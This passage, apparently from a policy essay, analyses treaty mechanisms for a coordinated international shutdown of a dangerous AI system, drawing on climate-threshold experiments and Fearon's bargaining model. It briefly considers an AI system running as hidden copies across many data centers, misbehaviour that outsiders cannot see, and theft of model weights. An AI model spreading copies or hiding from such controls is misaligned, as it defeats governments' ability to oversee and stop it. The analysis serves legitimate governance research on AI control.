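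Twenty groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per member, and 18 of them reached it. Ten of the 20 knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten reached the threshold. Another 20 groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips. Sixteen of them contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had at most a one in five chance, and they did not avoid it either.

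Students were also much less likely to keep their pledges when they did not know the threshold. When they knew it, 2% contributed less than they had pledged. When they did not, 82% did, or 75% if the size of the loss was uncertain too. Groups that were unsure only of the threshold set a higher average target than groups that knew it (166 chips compared with 152), but contributed less on average (77 compared with 151).

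Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how narrow the range has to be by running three more versions with another 300 students, keeping the average threshold at 150. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups contributed enough to be certain of escaping the loss, and the other six had a 30% to 80% chance of escaping it. When it lay between 140 and 160, or between 135 and 165, no group reached even the bottom of the range.

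Their theory had predicted a break like this. Within the uncertain range, buying another expensive chip costs a player €0.95, because €0.05 comes back. If the range is 10 chips wide, that chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by a tenth, which is worth €1.50. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75, so a selfish player keeps the money. The chip's value equals its cost when the range is 15/0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide.

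Later work mostly supports the result but qualifies it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people in Australia play in groups of six over ten rounds. When groups knew that the threshold was $120, 90% of them reached it. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, 30% contributed at least $120. Other groups started with the same wide range and were given a narrower one halfway through. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 raised the share contributing at least $120 to only 40%, while narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the share to 70%. With ten groups in each version, even the increase to 70% could have been due to chance.

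*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell) reports a larger experiment, with 750 people, in which uncertainty reduced contributions when groups had to give up about three quarters of their money, but not when half was enough. This is bad news for a shutdown, which would require governments to give up a lot.

The parallel with a treaty trigger is loose, because the students did not know how much joint effort would prevent the loss, whereas governments facing a vague trigger do not know whether they have a duty to act. The closest equivalent in a shutdown is uncertainty about how many hidden copies of a system exist. If a system runs in exactly four places, each government knows its order is indispensable, but if there might be anywhere from four to forty copies, each can tell itself that its order will probably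 change nothing. Registering data centers before an emergency would therefore help governments cooperate as well as find the computers.

The experiments still give some reason to prefer triggers that officials can check, such as the theft of a model's weights, over adjectives like "serious". Some of the AI escalation criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested are of this kind. The experiments also suggest that governments need not agree on how bad the loss would be. But every student knew the loss would be at least €10, whereas some governments may think an AI system poses no danger.

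### Objections to automatic triggers

An official who acts when the probability of danger is exactly 0.2 will be responding to a false alarm four times out of five, even if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose the danger would cause the same loss L in each of the four states. Together they lose 0.75L from each shutdown, so they lose 3.75L from five, slightly less than the 4L they would have lost from the one real danger among the five. If any state could start the clock at 0.05, the total time would fall to 28 hours, but the four would lose 15L from twenty shutdowns to prevent the same 4L loss.

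The best reply is to make stopping less disruptive. If a short pause were a tenth as disruptive as a full shutdown, the most reluctant state's threshold would fall from 0.4 to 0.04, and all four governments would be ready to pause when the warning arrived. This would eliminate the 44 hours of assessment without a new voting rule. The pause could lapse after a day or two unless the official confirmed the danger. Banks and hospitals would need a replacement, perhaps an older system, ready beforehand.

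Under the 1986 convention, the accident state judges for itself whether the trigger has been met. If the state with the most to lose, which has a threshold of 0.4, did the same in a shutdown, its determination would come 17 hours later than the official's. If fear of embarrassment doubled that state's costs, its threshold would be 0.8, and its determination would come 75 hours after the warning. Members can avoid these delays by making the state hand over its evidence and letting a named body decide.

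**Concealment.** If a government hides the incident, nobody sends a warning and the agreement's deadlines never start. Members could respond by accepting warnings from anyone, as the WHO does, and by treating silence as an admission. Suppose another state notices the system 24 hours after the developer does, the suspected government fails to answer within the next 24 hours, and the vote takes 6 hours. The whole shutdown would take 70 hours, which is 15 more than with an honest government but less than half of the 158 without an agreement. This rule fails if the government lies convincingly or if nobody outside can see the system misbehaving. Outsiders are more likely to miss a misbehaving AI system than radioactive fallout.

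**Parties that renege.** A government might vote for the shutdown and then keep its share of the system running, perhaps because the system becomes more valuable once everyone else has switched it off. Fearon (1998) models how states keep their promises in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, and finds that an agreement is easier to enforce if states care about the future, detect cheating quickly, gain little from cheating in the short term, and would be hurt by a breakdown in cooperation. Quick detection is the hardest of these conditions to meet for AI, because outsiders can see that a data center is using electricity but not which program it is running.

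Inspectors could check compliance, but governments may suspect them of spying. Fearon writes that Nikita Khrushchev refused American inspections of Soviet weapons because, he said, a mouse in a room with cheese will always go for the cheese. The two governments made progress only where they could monitor each other from a distance, as with the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests and later with the help of satellites. In an AI shutdown, members could let inspectors confirm only that particular machines were off, which would reveal less than examining the software. The threat of future retaliation would also be a weaker deterrent than in trade or arms control, because a single breach might do irreversible damage.

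**Misuse against a rival.** A government could invoke the agreement to cripple a competitor's most profitable system. The same order would stop the system on the government's own territory, but it might lose very little if it barely used the system. Requiring two states to request the shutdown would help. With the thresholds above, the second state is ready 13 hours after the warning, and the shutdown takes 41 hours in total instead of 28. Members could also make a state pay compensation for raising the alarm without evidence. That might discourage honest warnings too, so the rule should apply only to bad faith, which is hard to prove. Two allies could still act together against a third state, so a technical finding by a body that neither side controls seems the better safeguard, although it adds 14 hours.

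**States outside the agreement.** If a fifth country has a copy and has not joined, the hours that the four members save may be useless. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. If such restrictions hurt a country more than staying out benefits it, it will want to join, as long as it expects others to do so. Restricting the supply of advanced chips could put similar pressure on countries outside an AI agreement. Governments would have to do this years ahead, because cutting off new chips does not stop the ones already installed. A country that makes its own chips, or has stockpiled enough of them, could ignore the pressure.

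### Why the strongest agreement takes longest to negotiate

None of these models would save time until governments had agreed on a text. Making an emergency agreement permanent gives members good reason to keep their word, since they expect to deal with each other for decades. Fearon argues that the same expectation makes the agreement harder to conclude, because a government that will be bound by a clause for thirty years has more reason to hold out for a better one.

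In his model, two states have to choose between two possible deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each prefers a different one, and each waits for the other to give in. Let x and y be the values that the first state puts on its better and worse deals, c₁ and c₂ the yearly costs to the two states of having no agreement, and r the rate at which they discount the future. If the states do not settle at once, the average delay is

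(x − y) / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)))

When x is 1, y is 0 and both costs are 5, the average delay is one year at a discount rate of 10% a year, two years at 5% and six months at 20%. More patient governments hold out longer because the better deal is worth more to them and they lose less by waiting. For the same reason, Fearon expects faster settlement when the benefits of cooperation will be short-lived.

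The hardest clauses to settle in an AI agreement would be those on who makes the finding and how many votes can stop it. Governments could lower the stakes by agreeing to these clauses for two or three years at a time. They would lose some of the confidence that comes with a lasting commitment, and they might have to renegotiate just when they needed the agreement. But the field changes so quickly that they would probably have to revise the triggers by then anyway.

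Patience is only one cause of delay in this theory. Governments that doubt they can monitor each other have little reason to bargain seriously and may settle for a vague text that serves other political purposes. That could explain why the American and Chinese texts of September 2026 define no trigger, although governments taking a first step might also have left one out.

Fearon acknowledges limits to his theory. His two states choose between only two deals, while real negotiators can agree on something in between, and in some versions of bargaining theory that lets them settle immediately. His main example, the early Cold War arms race, fits the argument but does not test it. In negotiations with many parties, a state that holds out also risks the others going ahead without it, which pushes it to settle. That pressure works only on a state whose participation isn't essential, and a coordinated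 shutdown needs every host state.
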